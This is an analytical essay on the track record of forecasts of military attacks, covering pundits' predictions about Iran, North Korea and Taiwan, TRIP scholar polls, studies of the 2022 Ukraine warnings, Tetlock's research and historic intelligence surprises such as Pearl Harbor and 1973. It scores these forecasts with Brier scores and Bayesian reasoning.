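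Jewish Journal's *Israel Came Really Close to Attacking Iran and 4 Other Takeaways* (2019), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, says Israel came closest to attacking in 2012. US officials saw Israeli drones flying from Azerbaijan to spy on Iran and clusters of aircraft preparing for an attack, and Barak cancelled a joint exercise with the Americans so that it wouldn't clash with a strike. Netanyahu told the newspaper that he would have attacked if he had had a majority. The aircraft movements are stronger evidence than his claim, because he made it less than two weeks before an election in which one of his opponents was a general who had opposed the attack, which gave him a reason to sound resolute.

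If these accounts are right, Goldberg's figure was reasonable, but Bergman's prediction that Israel "will indeed strike" was far too confident. Their sources seem to have been right about what Netanyahu and Barak wanted, but the two men could not make the decision alone. Bergman himself reported in The New York Times that only the 14 members of the security cabinet could take Israel to war and that they had not yet voted. He also quoted Ya'alon calling for a credible military option as a last resort, but that quote did not indicate how Ya'alon acted in the meetings Barak described.

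The 2025 attack doesn't vindicate their reasoning either. Barak had told Bergman that Iran would soon enter an "immunity zone", after which an attack could no longer derail its nuclear programme. According to Foreign Policy, Israel thought this was nine months away and the United States thought 15. On that argument, Israel had to attack by about the spring of 2013 or lose its chance. Instead it attacked 12 years later, when the wars that followed October 2023 had left Iran and its allies much weaker. Forecasters can fairly claim to have been early if the cause they named eventually brought about the attack, but different conditions produced this one.

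People who correctly predicted peace could also be right for the wrong reason. The analyst Meir Javedanfar told RFE/RL in 2010 that an Israeli attack without American permission was very unlikely, since even Bush had refused to give it. By Netanyahu's account, American opposition was not what stopped him. The accuracy of an undated denial, like that of an undated alarm, depends on the period it is judged over. Sick's "no, they will not" was right about 2012, the year under discussion, but if it meant all future years, it became false in June 2025.

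### The North Korea odds of 2017

North Korea tested a large nuclear device in September 2017, and President Trump publicly threatened its leader, Kim Jong Un. Unlike most commentators on Iran, many people gave numerical probabilities of conflict. Nicholas Kristof collected several in a column that Gulf News reprinted that November. The National Interest's *Is America Headed toward War with North Korea?* (2017) added others for the coming year, and Political Wire's *Graham Sees 30% Chance Trump Attacks North Korea* (2017) reported the estimate Senator Lindsey Graham had given The Atlantic. No attack came, and Trump met Kim in June 2018. The Brier scores in the table are calculated as if every forecast ran to the end of 2018, although only some of the forecasters set that limit.

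| Forecaster | Chance | Event and window | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Walt, Harvard | 5% | Military conflict in 2018 | 0.003 |
| John Brennan, former CIA director | 20–25% | War, no date | 0.04–0.06 |
| Lindsey Graham, Republican senator | 30% | US use of force, no date | 0.09 |
| Joel Wit, Johns Hopkins | 40% | War, no date | 0.16 |
| Harry Kazianis, Center for the National Interest | Just under 50% | War, in a discussion of 2018 | Just under 0.25 |
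| Richard Haass, Council on Foreign Relations | About 50% | War, no date | 0.25 |
| Tammy Duckworth, Democratic senator | Over 50% | Trump orders a strike, no date | Over 0.25 |
| Former State Department official | 55% | War or a strike in 2018 | 0.30 |

A single peaceful outcome is weak evidence that Walt was a good forecaster and Haass a poor one. Peace had a 95% chance if Walt was right and a 50% chance if Haass was, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should afterwards think Walt about twice as credible (1.9 to 1). It would take five such crises in a row, all peaceful, to push the odds past 20 to 1. Walt's and Brennan's forecasts were closer together, so separating them to the same degree would take 15. The eight forecasts all concern one event, so they do not count as eight separate tests.

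When a predicted strike doesn't happen, it counts much more against a forecaster who was nearly certain than against one who was less sure. On Kent's scale, "almost certain" meant about 93%. If Morris meant something similar by "almost surely" in 2008, he saw only about a 7% chance that the following months would pass without a strike, as they did.

The base rate is another reason to doubt the higher figures. About one in five crises that open without violence goes on to serious clashes or war, which is close to Brennan's estimate. Those who said 50% needed evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about four. They may have had some, since Graham relayed private conversations in which Trump said he would choose war over letting the North Korean programme continue. But a president who wants the other side to give way has good reason to let senators repeat such statements.

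Graham also said that the chance would rise to 70% if North Korea tested another nuclear bomb. It didn't test one in 2018, so that forecast can't be checked. The forecast was also useful for North Korean officials to read, which makes it hard to know whether Graham was estimating a risk or issuing a warning.

Reports of a forecast can leave out the forecaster's uncertainty. Haass told Kristof that he didn't know whether the odds were 40%, 50% or 60%, only that they were far from negligible. The World's *The risks of war with North Korea in 2018* (2017) reported this as 50-50. In the same article, the analyst Isaac Stone Fish correctly predicted that there would be no war in 2018. He admitted that this was partly holiday optimism, and said a skirmish with a few deaths was far more likely than a war.

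### Dates for a war over Taiwan

US officers have given the most prominent dates for a war with China. In early 2023 General Mike Minihan, who then led the Air Force's transport and refuelling command, wrote in a memo to his officers that his gut told him they would fight China in 2025. He reasoned that Taiwan's presidential election in 2024 would give Xi Jinping a pretext and that the US election that year would distract America. No war came in 2025. The superforecasters who gave UnHerd their estimates had been far less confident, putting the median chance of a conflict over Taiwan before 2026 at 14%.

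The memo's main purpose, however, was to make crews train harder, and an early date serves that purpose better than an accurate one. Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told the Senate in March 2021 that China might move against Taiwan within six years. If that period ends in March 2027 without such a move, it will not show much about his judgment, because he said only "might".

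### Confident denials

People who say that no attack is coming are usually right, but the exceptions can be serious. In February 2022, about two weeks before Russia's full invasion, Al Jazeera published Harun Yilmaz's opinion article *No, Russia will not invade Ukraine*. On 15 February Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, mocked journalists for repeating American reports that Russia would invade the next morning. Russia did not invade that morning, but it did on the 24th, and Snowden then said publicly that he had got it wrong.

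Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, made a similar mistake in June 2025, when Israel was bombing Iran and Trump was deciding whether to join in. Drezner wrote that if Trump was going to bomb Iran "he would have deployed by now". The US bombed Iran within days. In *Drezner: Wrong Again!!* (2025), he admitted the error and suggested that favourable television coverage of Israel's success had swayed Trump. His inference from deployment was also weak, because the B-2 bombers that dropped the heaviest bombs flew from their base in Missouri and did not need to be moved to the region first.

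That same week, on Thursday 19 June, Hersh (2025) reported in *What I Have Been Told Is Coming in Iran* that heavy American bombing was likely "as early as this weekend". The bombing came on the night of 21 June, Washington time, so his specific, short-term forecast was right. Hersh credited Israeli insiders and American officials whom he had relied on for decades, so the success is better evidence of his access that week than of a method other analysts could copy.

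### Ten weeks in 2025 and 2026

Between mid-December 2025 and the end of February 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and Iran, and commentators gave warnings and reassurances about each.

| Who | When | Claim | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker Carlson, talk-show host | 17 December | Trump would announce war on Venezuela | That evening | No announcement; open attack 17 days later |
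| Tom Rogan, Washington Examiner | 14 January | A US strike on Iran was imminent | Not stated | No strike for 45 days |
| Unnamed Trump adviser | 18 February | 90% chance of military action against Iran | The next few weeks | Attack 10 days later |
| Amos Yadlin, former Israeli military intelligence chief | 18 February | Think twice about flying abroad | The coming weekend | Quiet weekend; attack on the following Saturday |
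| Oded Ailam, former Mossad official | 19 February | No strike on Iran | "The next week or two" | Attack 9 days later |
| Raz Zimmt, Institute for National Security Studies | 19 February | "Days, not weeks", but perhaps 14 days | Up to 14 days | Attack 9 days later |

Carlson was passing on what a member of Congress had told him. Ukrainian News' *Carlson says Trump may declare war against Venezuela in the morning* reported that he didn't know whether it would happen. Antiwar.com's *Trump Doesn't Mention Venezuela War Plans in Evening Address* (2025) conceded that night that the site had a similar story from a source on Capitol Hill. Carlson and Antiwar.com may both have been repeating a single rumour in Congress, so their stories may not have confirmed each other as they seemed to. Ara's *Trump exaggerates his presidential achievements in speech* reported that Trump spent the address praising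 his own record.

Rogan's case is the most instructive because he explained it himself. On 14 January flight trackers showed many US refuelling aircraft leaving Al Udeid air base in Qatar at once. Iran had closed its airspace, Western embassies in Tehran had shut, and a source had given him further hints. Rogan reasoned that the tankers were either supporting a major strike or moving out of reach of Iranian retaliation, and that both meant an attack was close. On 27 January, in *Imminent Iran idiocy* (2026), he retracted the claim and apologised to readers.

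In his retraction, Rogan blamed his mistake partly on treating good indications as knowledge of a decision. He also said he had compared the case with Trump's raids on Iran in June 2025 and Venezuela in January 2026, and forgotten June 2019, when Iran shot down a US drone and Trump called off a retaliatory strike. The base rates also suggest that good indications leave much doubt. In the worked example, an embassy order and a tanker surge together raised the chance of a strike in a given week from 4% to at most 38%. Rogan had other signs as well, but they overlapped with these, because a government that expects an attack closes its airspace for the same reasons that embassies close.

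The danger Rogan saw was real. According to Axios (2026), Trump had come close to striking Iran that month over the killing of protesters, then chose to negotiate while building up forces. Rogan therefore has a much better claim than Bergman to have been early, since the attack came 45 days later and grew out of the same confrontation, but he was wrong to call it "imminent". In his retraction, he praised a post by the commentator Inez Stepman, who had written that bombing "or SOMETHING" was imminent that night. He may have been joking, but her post avoided his error only because it was too vague for anyone to easily prove it wrong.

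By 18 February the warnings were better founded. The Axios reporter Barak Ravid wrote that a major war "could begin very soon", and described two aircraft carriers, hundreds of fighter jets and more than 150 military cargo flights. The adviser's 90% estimate comes from the same reporting, as relayed in *United States Close to Full-Scale Attack on Iran?* (Chauhan, 2026). It was a good forecast because it gave a high probability and a window of weeks, but it came from inside the government that was threatening Iran. Not every analyst wanted to make a prediction. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told The Guardian that the build-up gave Trump the option of a wide bombing campaign, but asked what it was for (RUSI, *Iran deal prospects will be clear within 10 days, Trump says*, 2026).

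Yadlin's remark prompted hundreds of calls to the Israeli army's civil-defence branch. In *‘Don’t change your weekend plans,’ experts say amid media frenzy*, Jewish Insider asked other specialists whether he was right. Zimmt pointed out that a second aircraft carrier, the USS Gerald Ford, was still on its way. Ailam thought that Trump would exhaust the talks first. Both were right that there would be no strike that weekend. Ailam also correctly ruled out a strike in the coming week, though one came two days after that week ended.

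Ailam's "week or two" was right only if it meant one week. Zimmt's range, from days to two weeks, included the attack. That range was wide, but it fairly reflected the uncertainty at the time. On 21 February, the Polymarket price for a strike by the end of the month was only 20%.

Yadlin's advice is harder to call an error. He said only that he would hesitate to fly, not that an attack would come that weekend. Even if the chance of an attack was one in ten, that was sensible advice for someone who could not risk being stranded.

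Around 20 February, DW (2026) reported that Trump said Iran had at most 10 to 15 days to make a deal. He had set an upper limit without promising to wait 10 days, and the attack came before 10 days had passed.

### Who gains from an alarm

Explaining his failed forecast, Goldberg told Salon's *Whatever happened to that war with Iran?* (2011) that he and his colleagues had chosen a framing that would "drive concentrated attention" to a serious problem. He also said that a chance above 50 per cent still left a chance of 40-odd per cent that nothing would happen. This is a fair defence of the number, since one miss at 55 per cent proves little, but not of the headline, "Israel is getting ready to bomb Iran", which left out that uncertainty. The Atlantic's editor, James Bennet, said that the story held up very well, and pointed to the debate it had provoked. By that standard an article can succeed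 whether or not the attack comes. JTA's *Jeff Goldberg & the attack on Iran* concluded instead that journalists shouldn't make predictions at all.

Sources have their own reasons for talking to journalists. Goldberg's estimate summarized the views of current and former Israeli officials, most of them anonymous. He conceded in the article that Israel gained by letting Washington think Israel might attack, but maintained that nobody had organized a campaign to persuade him. Javedanfar thought the officials wanted to frighten Iran into a deal and push Russia and China towards sanctions. Bergman quoted a US official who could not tell whether the Israelis believed their own estimates or were exaggerating to make Washington act.

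Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether a threat to attack was a bluff. By March 2012 Goldberg was suggesting that Israel might have been bluffing, according to Slavin in *Atlantic's Goldberg Discusses Israel vs. Iran; Boycott Idea*. According to later accounts, Israel came closest to attacking that year. Bergman's guess that the leaders were both planning a strike and using the threat as pressure fits the later evidence better. The pressure may also have worked. Dennis Ross, who advised President Obama, said that the threat of an Israeli attack had "without a doubt" helped to bring about the negotiations with Iran. If a warning of a strike leads to diplomacy that prevents the strike, nobody can tell whether the warning was a good forecast.

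Governments that have decided to attack may prefer silence. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, written in response to Goldberg, noted that Israel gave no warning before it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Public talk of an attack is therefore an ambiguous sign, and a journalist's access to officials is least useful when they talk most freely. Silence isn't a dependable sign either, since the February 2026 attack followed a lot of public talk.

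### Nobody has kept the full score

Almost every forecast from 2006 to 2012 in the first table failed, but critics gathered many of them to show that such predictions fail. The table therefore does not give an error rate. The lists made after the 2026 war have the same flaw. Jacobin's *The Iran War’s Most Embarrassingly Wrong Pundits* (2026) picked eight hawkish commentators for being wrong. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These Iran War Takes Aged Like Whole Milk* chose errors from both camps, but most concern oil prices, shipping or the survival of the regime rather than whether or when the attack would come.

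Successful predictions get the same treatment. After the US raid in June 2025, Republic World's *This 88-Year-Old Reporter Predicted How US Would Attack Iran* (2025) praised Hersh's report as exactly right. These lists leave out people who said, in any of the hundreds of uneventful weeks, that nothing would happen that week. Few readers remember those forecasts, which were usually right.

Unmitigated Wisdom's anonymous report *Who Should We Believe About Iran?* (2026) attempts a more systematic assessment. It graded 113 predictions by 15 commentators on a five-point scale from false to true, and found that opponents of military action had been right more often than supporters, by 69.5% to 58.6%. These results are a weak guide to how well commentators predict strikes, because the author chose both the commentators and the predictions, no commentator has more than nine predictions, and few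 of the predictions concern the start of an attack. In one of those few, the former UN weapons inspector Scott Ritter forecast a US attack on Iran in June 2005 that did not happen.

The scores also contain an inconsistency. The political scientist John Mearsheimer ranks first with 86.1%, supposedly for seven correct predictions and one mostly correct one. On the report's scale, that record would score 97%, or about 92% after the statistical smoothing the report seems to apply.

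Philip Tetlock's long study of expert judgment followed a fixed group of people through many political forecasts, but nobody has done the same for all of pundits' predictions about military strikes. Such a study would require choosing the commentators before a crisis, recording every statement they made about an attack, including the dull ones, and agreeing on what "soon" and "could" meant before anyone knew the outcome.

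## Do specialists do better when polled as a group?

Polls of specialists avoid some of the problems with pundits. Everyone answers the same question within the same few days or weeks, and the pollsters publish every answer, so nobody can pick out the memorable ones afterwards. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary in Virginia conducts the longest-running series of such polls. When a crisis is in the news, it contacts every international relations scholar it can find in the United States.

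*TRIP Snap Poll I* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) was the first of these polls and ran from the evening of 24 February to midnight on 27 February 2014. Of the 2,805 scholars contacted, 905 answered the question "Will Russian military forces intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine?" Only 14% said yes. The seizure of Crimea began on the poll's last day, before the final answers came in.

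Knowing the region barely helped. Among scholars of Russia and Eastern Europe, 12.6% said yes. (The report gives their number as 27, but the percentages fit only 127.) Good Authority, a political science site, reanalysed the raw data and found that people whose main or secondary field was Russia or international security did slightly better. Scholars at the 25 top-ranked universities did worst, as did those who identified with the liberal school, which stresses law and institutions. The site also cautioned that such comparisons are weak, because a group of conspiracy theorists who expect an invasion in every crisis would have scored highest.

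So the questions about attacks that never happened matter as much as the famous miss. The table lists the TRIP questions on the use of force that had a reasonably clear outcome.

| Poll | Question, shortened | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Will Russian forces intervene in Ukraine? | 905 | 14% | 57% | 29% | Seizure of Crimea |
| February 2014 | Will the US use force if Syria misses its deadline to give up chemical weapons? | 905 | 4% | 88% | 8% | No US attack over the deadline |
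| December 2021 to January 2022 | Will Russia use force against Ukraine in the next year? | 378 | 56% | 20% | 24% | Full invasion |
| December 2021 to January 2022 | Will China use force against Taiwan in the next year? | 341 | 11% | 69% | 21% | No attack |
| June 2025 | Will the US use force if Iran rejects Trump's ultimatum? | 752 | 32% | 20% | 48% | US bombing |

The more common of the two definite answers was right on every question except Crimea in 2014. Even on Crimea, 20% of the scholars who gave a definite answer expected Russia to intervene, which is higher than the headline figure. By the same measure, 13% expected an attack on Taiwan and 4% expected one on Syria, neither of which happened. All three attacks that did happen therefore had a higher share of "yes" answers than these two. Five questions are too few to prove much, and Taiwan in 2022 was an easy case.

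### What a "yes" is worth

The share of people who answer "yes" in a poll can differ widely from the probability they assign to the event. If 900 scholars all thought that an attack had a 45% chance, every one of them could reasonably answer "no", and the poll result would be 0%.

Peterson, Powers and Tierney (2025), in *TRIP Snap Poll 23 Report*, asked scholars for both yes-or-no predictions and probabilities between 18 and 22 June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran. Although 90% expected Iran to defy Trump's ultimatum, only 32% said that the United States would use force if it did. Another 48% answered "don't know", and many of them presumably thought the chance was near 50%. On average, the scholars put the chance that US forces would become directly engaged within a year at 54%. That average earns a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for a coin flip. The score may overstate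 how well the scholars predicted the strikes, because the poll stayed open for a day after the United States bombed Iran.

In the same poll, 83% of the scholars said that the United States should not attack Iran if it defied the ultimatum. Yet more scholars expected an attack than ruled one out, so they were not simply predicting what they wanted.

### The easier question of 2022

TRIP's poll before the invasion of Ukraine looks like a success, and Taiwan News later wrote that it had predicted the invasion. The poll ran from 16 December 2021 to 31 January 2022 and put the Ukraine question to about half of its 760 respondents (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022, *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*). *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave a slightly smaller count of 362 answers, with almost the same percentages. It also gave separate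 results for 60 regional specialists, of whom 60% said yes, 20% said no and 20% didn't know. The margin of error on 60 answers is about 12 points, so the specialists' results can't be distinguished from everyone else's.

However, the question asked whether Russia would use force within a year against Ukrainian troops, or in parts of Ukraine where it wasn't already operating, not whether it would invade. An artillery barrage on Ukrainian trenches in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed forces had been fighting since 2014, would have counted. A scholar who thought some use of force was 70% likely, with a one-in-five chance that it would be a full invasion, put the chance of a full invasion at only 14% (70% × 20%), but would have answered "yes" and been counted as right.

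Some analysts did hold views like this. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that tracks military campaigns, wrote in its *Ukraine Indicators Update* (2021) of 7 December that it had consistently considered an invasion of unoccupied Ukraine highly unlikely. Three days later, ISW's *Forecast Series* (2021) called an invasion that winter "very unlikely" because of the risks and costs to Putin, though it urged governments to prepare for one. In January, ISW's partner, the Critical Threats Project, considered an air and missile campaign much likelier than a ground invasion to seize Kyiv and other big cities, according to *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine* (2022). Anyone who agreed would have passed TRIP's test while being wrong about the ground invasion. The analysts did correctly forecast that Russia would move forces into Belarus, one of the places from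 which it attacked.

Marginal Revolution judged the regional specialists harshly, saying that they lagged behind two reporters at the Washington Post, which had reported on 3 December that Russia was planning an offensive with 175,000 troops. That information was public, but the blog made the comparison after the invasion. A reader who had trusted every well-sourced report of a coming strike on Iran between 2006 and 2012 would have been repeatedly wrong. The scholars' restraint about Taiwan counts in their favour because it shows that they weren't answering yes to every question.

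### Questions that can't be scored

Polling a large group doesn't help if the question is vague. After the invasion of Ukraine, *Snap Poll 17* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) asked scholars whether a Chinese attack on Taiwan in the next year had become more or less likely than a month earlier. According to Taiwan News, 866 of the 4,598 scholars contacted replied between 10 and 14 March. About 46% said neither, 34% less likely and 20% more likely. China did not attack, which is consistent with all three answers because the question was about a change in the risk, not its size.

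*Middle East Scholar Barometer* (Telhami and Lynch, 2026) found that 75% of 641 scholars of the Middle East thought the likelihood of a US war with Iran had "substantially increased" under Trump. This doesn't show how likely they thought war was, since a rise from 2% to 10% or from 20% to 90% would justify that answer. The survey ran from 19 February to 11 March 2026, so some respondents answered after the war had started.

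Even forecasts made on a numerical scale can be graded too generously. In September 2015, TRIP asked scholars to rate the likelihood of a violent confrontation in the South China Sea over the next five years from 0 to 10, and 72% chose 5 or less. *A Look Back at Past Predictions* (Scanlon 2019), a light-hearted review by a student working for the project, counted this as one of the scholars' successes. But the five years had not ended, and a rating of 5 would hardly be a successful forecast of peace.

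### Did German experts see the invasion coming?

Specialists can express more in published analysis than in a yes-or-no answer. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) reconstructed what specialists in Germany wrote about the Ukraine crisis between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022. Michaels found 325 items from four research institutes and four individual academics, then removed paywalled and irrelevant pieces and most academic ones. Michaels concluded that the great majority of the warnings were timely, accurate and convincing.

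Some individual forecasts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine were impressive. On 21 December 2021, Gustav Gressel wrote that Russia should be able to launch a large-scale invasion in January or February. On 16 February, Margarete Klein thought an invasion reaching beyond the Donbas was likely and imminent. Others were less accurate. In mid-December, Dumitru Minzarari expected Russia to attack if its demands were not met, but considered the risk of a large-scale conventional invasion very small. In late January, Klein thought an open invasion of the Donbas was the most likely outcome. On 21 February, Gwendolyn Sasse considered a large-scale attack more and more likely, but not before the 25th, and it began on the 24th.

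The way Michaels selected the experts could easily have made the result look better than it should. One of the four institutes, LibMod, is more of an advocacy group than a research centre. It was founded in response to Russia's conflict with Ukraine, and it also published work by two of the four academics. Michaels chose the academics partly for their prominence in public debate and their written work. That left out Johannes Varwick, a well-connected professor who took a more conciliatory line towards Russia but commented mostly on air. Michaels says that nobody was excluded for reaching a different conclusion, and there is no reason to doubt this, but a neutral rule that favours written work can still exclude dissenters who mostly comment on air.

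The larger problem is that Michaels collected warnings and included reassuring statements mainly where they qualified a warning, so the study can't measure what share of expert opinion was right. It also can't measure precision, the share of warnings that prove correct, because it covers only one crisis, which ended in war. The same writers might have sounded just as alarmed in spring 2021, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then withdrew many of them.

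Michaels interviewed six outside experts, many of whom had warned of an invasion. Most still thought or hoped until the end that Moscow would hold back because invading would do Russia too much harm. They had warned that an invasion was possible and would be terrible, not that it would probably happen. Their warnings would have helped a government that wanted to prepare, which was Michaels's main concern, but they are weaker evidence of whether the experts could predict the attack.

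*Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) reviewed English-language experts' forecasts from late 2021 until Russia invaded Ukraine and found that an overwhelming majority considered a full invasion improbable. These experts usually argued that Russia would face a long war, sanctions and isolation, so a government that weighed the likely losses against the gains would hold back. The Kyiv Independent's *How probable is large-scale war in Ukraine?* reported a similar view from the Center for Defense Strategies in Kyiv, that an invasion to capture most or all of the country "seems unlikely" in the near future.

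Most of these experts were right about the costs. Timofeev, who had himself thought an invasion too costly, made this point three weeks into the war in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen* (2022). Their mistake was to assume that Putin saw the same costs. Driedger and Polianskii argue that the Russian leadership had become steadily more willing to take risks since the mid-2000s and was wrongly certain that the war would be easy and the sanctions mild. There was little public evidence of either before the invasion. Driedger and Polianskii admit that they too had thought an invasion unlikely.

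Their review doesn't use a systematic sample either. They looked for the most prominent forecasts in English, while Michaels looked for warnings in Germany, and this difference probably explains much of the contrast. Neither study shows that German experts were better forecasters than British or American ones.

### A yearly list of thirty conflicts

For eighteen years, the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, has surveyed American officials and experts about the coming year's conflicts. *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) covered thirty scenarios and went to about 15,000 people in November 2025, of whom about 620 replied. They rated how likely each scenario was and how much it would affect the United States. "High" likelihood meant probable or highly likely, "moderate" meant an even chance, and "low" meant improbable.

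The survey did well on Venezuela, where respondents rated the likelihood of direct US strikes as high and US forces struck across the country on 3 January. They gave renewed fighting between Iran and Israel an even chance, and it began on 28 February.

But respondents rated 28 of the 30 scenarios as having at least an even chance. Taken literally, those ratings imply that at least 14 of the 28 should happen in an average year, including about half of a group that contains armed clashes between Russia and NATO, an armed confrontation in Korea and renewed fighting between India and Pakistan. That is hard to reconcile with past crises, because only about one in five of those that began without violence led to serious fighting. Many respondents probably chose "moderate" as the middle option and did not mean 50%. Several other scenarios, such as an intensification of the war in Ukraine, are much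 easier to predict because they concern wars already under way.

No published study seems to have scored the survey against later events. The 2018 edition shows why that would be hard. According to Defense One's *Global Conflicts to Watch in 2018*, 436 respondents put two moderately likely scenarios at the top of the list, a war between the United States and North Korea and an armed confrontation between Iran and the United States or one of its allies. The United States and North Korea did not go to war. Israeli and Iranian forces exchanged fire in Syria in May 2018, but whether that counts as the Iranian scenario depends on how strictly it is read. Defense One also noted that the previous year's survey had missed the mass violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

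The ratings are still useful for their stated purpose of helping officials decide which conflicts to try to prevent. A dangerous scenario with a 10% chance may deserve more attention than a minor one with an 80% chance.

### Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs

The classic evidence on expert forecasting is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Tetlock asked them about their own field and about others, which let him test whether specialist knowledge helped.

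Expertise helped very little. Experts forecasting in their own field did about as well as well-informed people from outside it. They did better than a group of undergraduates but worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not. Famous experts tended to be less accurate than obscure ones. Good Authority noted a similar pattern in the 2014 poll, where scholars at top universities did poorly, though the poll covered only one event.

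The clearest difference was in how people thought. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and expect to be wrong. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, where they had the most material to defend their theory with. Driedger and Polianskii believe the pattern held in 2022, because the better forecasts of the invasion considered several causes and stated their assumptions. This is plausible, but they knew the outcome when they decided which forecasts were better.

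Tetlock also recorded the excuses people made for failed forecasts, such as that the event had nearly happened or that only the timing was wrong. Defenders of the old predictions about Iran could make both excuses. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* criticizes most analysts for predicting the course of the war after February 2022 as confidently as they had made predictions before.

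Tetlock later objected to the popular summary of his result, that experts are no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. He argued that the average hid a group with modest but real foresight, and that accuracy was better on questions about the next year and fell towards chance at about five years. The Good Judgment tournaments, which began in 2011, showed that some people are reliably accurate on short-range questions and that training and teamwork improve others' accuracy. Most questions about strikes are also short-range.

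Tetlock's simple rules also look less impressive at predicting the onset of war. For two states at peace, projecting the recent past forward is much like always predicting that war will never happen.

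## How often do intelligence services see an attack coming, and why do they miss it?

Tetlock's experts worked mostly from public information. Intelligence services can also intercept messages, photograph bases from orbit and pay informants, so they should have an advantage in predicting attacks. Nobody knows how large it is, because most services keep their forecasts secret and few have scored them. The most familiar evidence is a short list of disasters compiled by historians. The list is useful for studying how warnings go wrong, but it can't show how often they do, because it includes only failures.

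### Four surprises

On 27 November 1941 the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning that named the Philippines, the Thai or Malay peninsula and possibly Borneo as the likely targets. Japan attacked the Philippines and Malaya on the first day of the war and Borneo a week later. But Japanese carriers also struck the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, which the warning had not named as a target.

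In December 1940, a year before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch of the US Navy wrote that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there (Copple 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). In the weeks before the attack, the Japanese carriers kept radio silence while stations on land sent false traffic, and the US fleet's intelligence officer took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. About an hour before the attack, radar operators reported a group of aircraft approaching, but the duty officer assumed they were American bombers due from the mainland.

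Stalin had much more warning of the German attack of 22 June 1941. Some three million German soldiers stood near the Soviet border, and the historian Barton Whaley later counted 84 separate warnings, including some from the British government and from Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo. Stalin concluded that Hitler would not open a second front while Britain was undefeated, and would in any case present demands first. He also suspected the British of trying to drag him into the war, which was reasonable because they badly needed an ally. Several of the warnings gave dates that passed without an attack.

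The CIA's own history, *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), describes what its officers knew before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. In mid-September a source reported that the two armies would move into place under the guise of training. On 29 September another report described a planned Syrian assault by at least four divisions on a front 80 kilometres wide, with the units due in position by the end of the month. On 4 October the US agencies still judged major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". In a paper published on the day of the attack, analysts wrote that war made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria's president.

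One American office, the State Department's intelligence bureau, had done better. In a memorandum of 31 May 1973, published by the National Security Archive (2013), it called war by autumn a "better than even bet". The main author, Roger Merrick, reasoned that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would attack to force the great powers into diplomacy, whatever happened on the battlefield. The department's regional office rejected this view, and senior officials took comfort from Israeli assurances that there was no danger.

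In July 1990 American satellites showed Iraqi divisions massing near Kuwait, about 100,000 soldiers by the end of the month. Most officials in Washington, and the Arab leaders they consulted, thought Saddam Hussein was pressuring Kuwait over oil prices and debts, or would at most seize some border territory. Charles Allen, the CIA officer responsible for warning, put the chance of an attack above 60% on 25 July and warned again on 1 August. Iraq invaded the next day and occupied all of Kuwait.

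These surprises differ in how much time they left for a response. An article in Small Wars Journal calls Pearl Harbor a tactical surprise, because American planners had prepared for a war with Japan for decades, and the invasion of Kuwait a strategic one, because it happened too quickly for Washington to deter it. In all four cases somebody predicted the attack, but such predictions are easy to find afterward, because when many officials write about a crisis, at least one will usually have predicted whatever happens.

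### The alarm that came five months early

Israel prepared for war in the spring of 1973, when Sadat was threatening to attack and Arab forces were moving. The chief of staff, General David Elazar, favoured mobilizing, although his intelligence chief, General Eli Zeira, advised against it. The resulting alert was code-named Blue-White. In the CIA's *Assessment of Indications of Hostilities Between the Arab States and Israel* (1973), dated 5 May, the agency's director noted that the Israelis were probably more worried than their own intelligence assessments suggested, since those assessments still held that Sadat would not go to war.

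No attack came. American analysts had also judged one improbable. In an assessment of 15 May, CIA (1973) reasoned that Sadat understood how severe the consequences would be and did not really want to break the deadlock by force. The same reasoning failed in October, but because it had been right in May, the analysts who relied on it had good reason to trust it more.

The May alert cost Israel millions, embarrassed its leaders and made later warnings less credible, according to Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force intelligence officer, in Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026). Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack, told the political scientist Richard Betts that the Israeli command had thought war more likely in May than in October. Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) reports in a footnote that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively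 against the intelligence officers because he had been wrong in May.

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is rational, and Bayes' rule shows roughly how much. Suppose Israeli ministers had thought Elazar equally likely to be a good judge, whose alarms come true 60% of the time, or a poor one, whose alarms come true 10% of the time. They should have given his first alarm a 35% chance of coming true. After it failed, the chance that he was a good judge would fall from 50% to 31%, and the chance that his next alarm would come true would be 25%. A one-in-four risk of a war on two fronts would still justify expensive precautions, so a single false alarm is a poor reason to ignore the next one.

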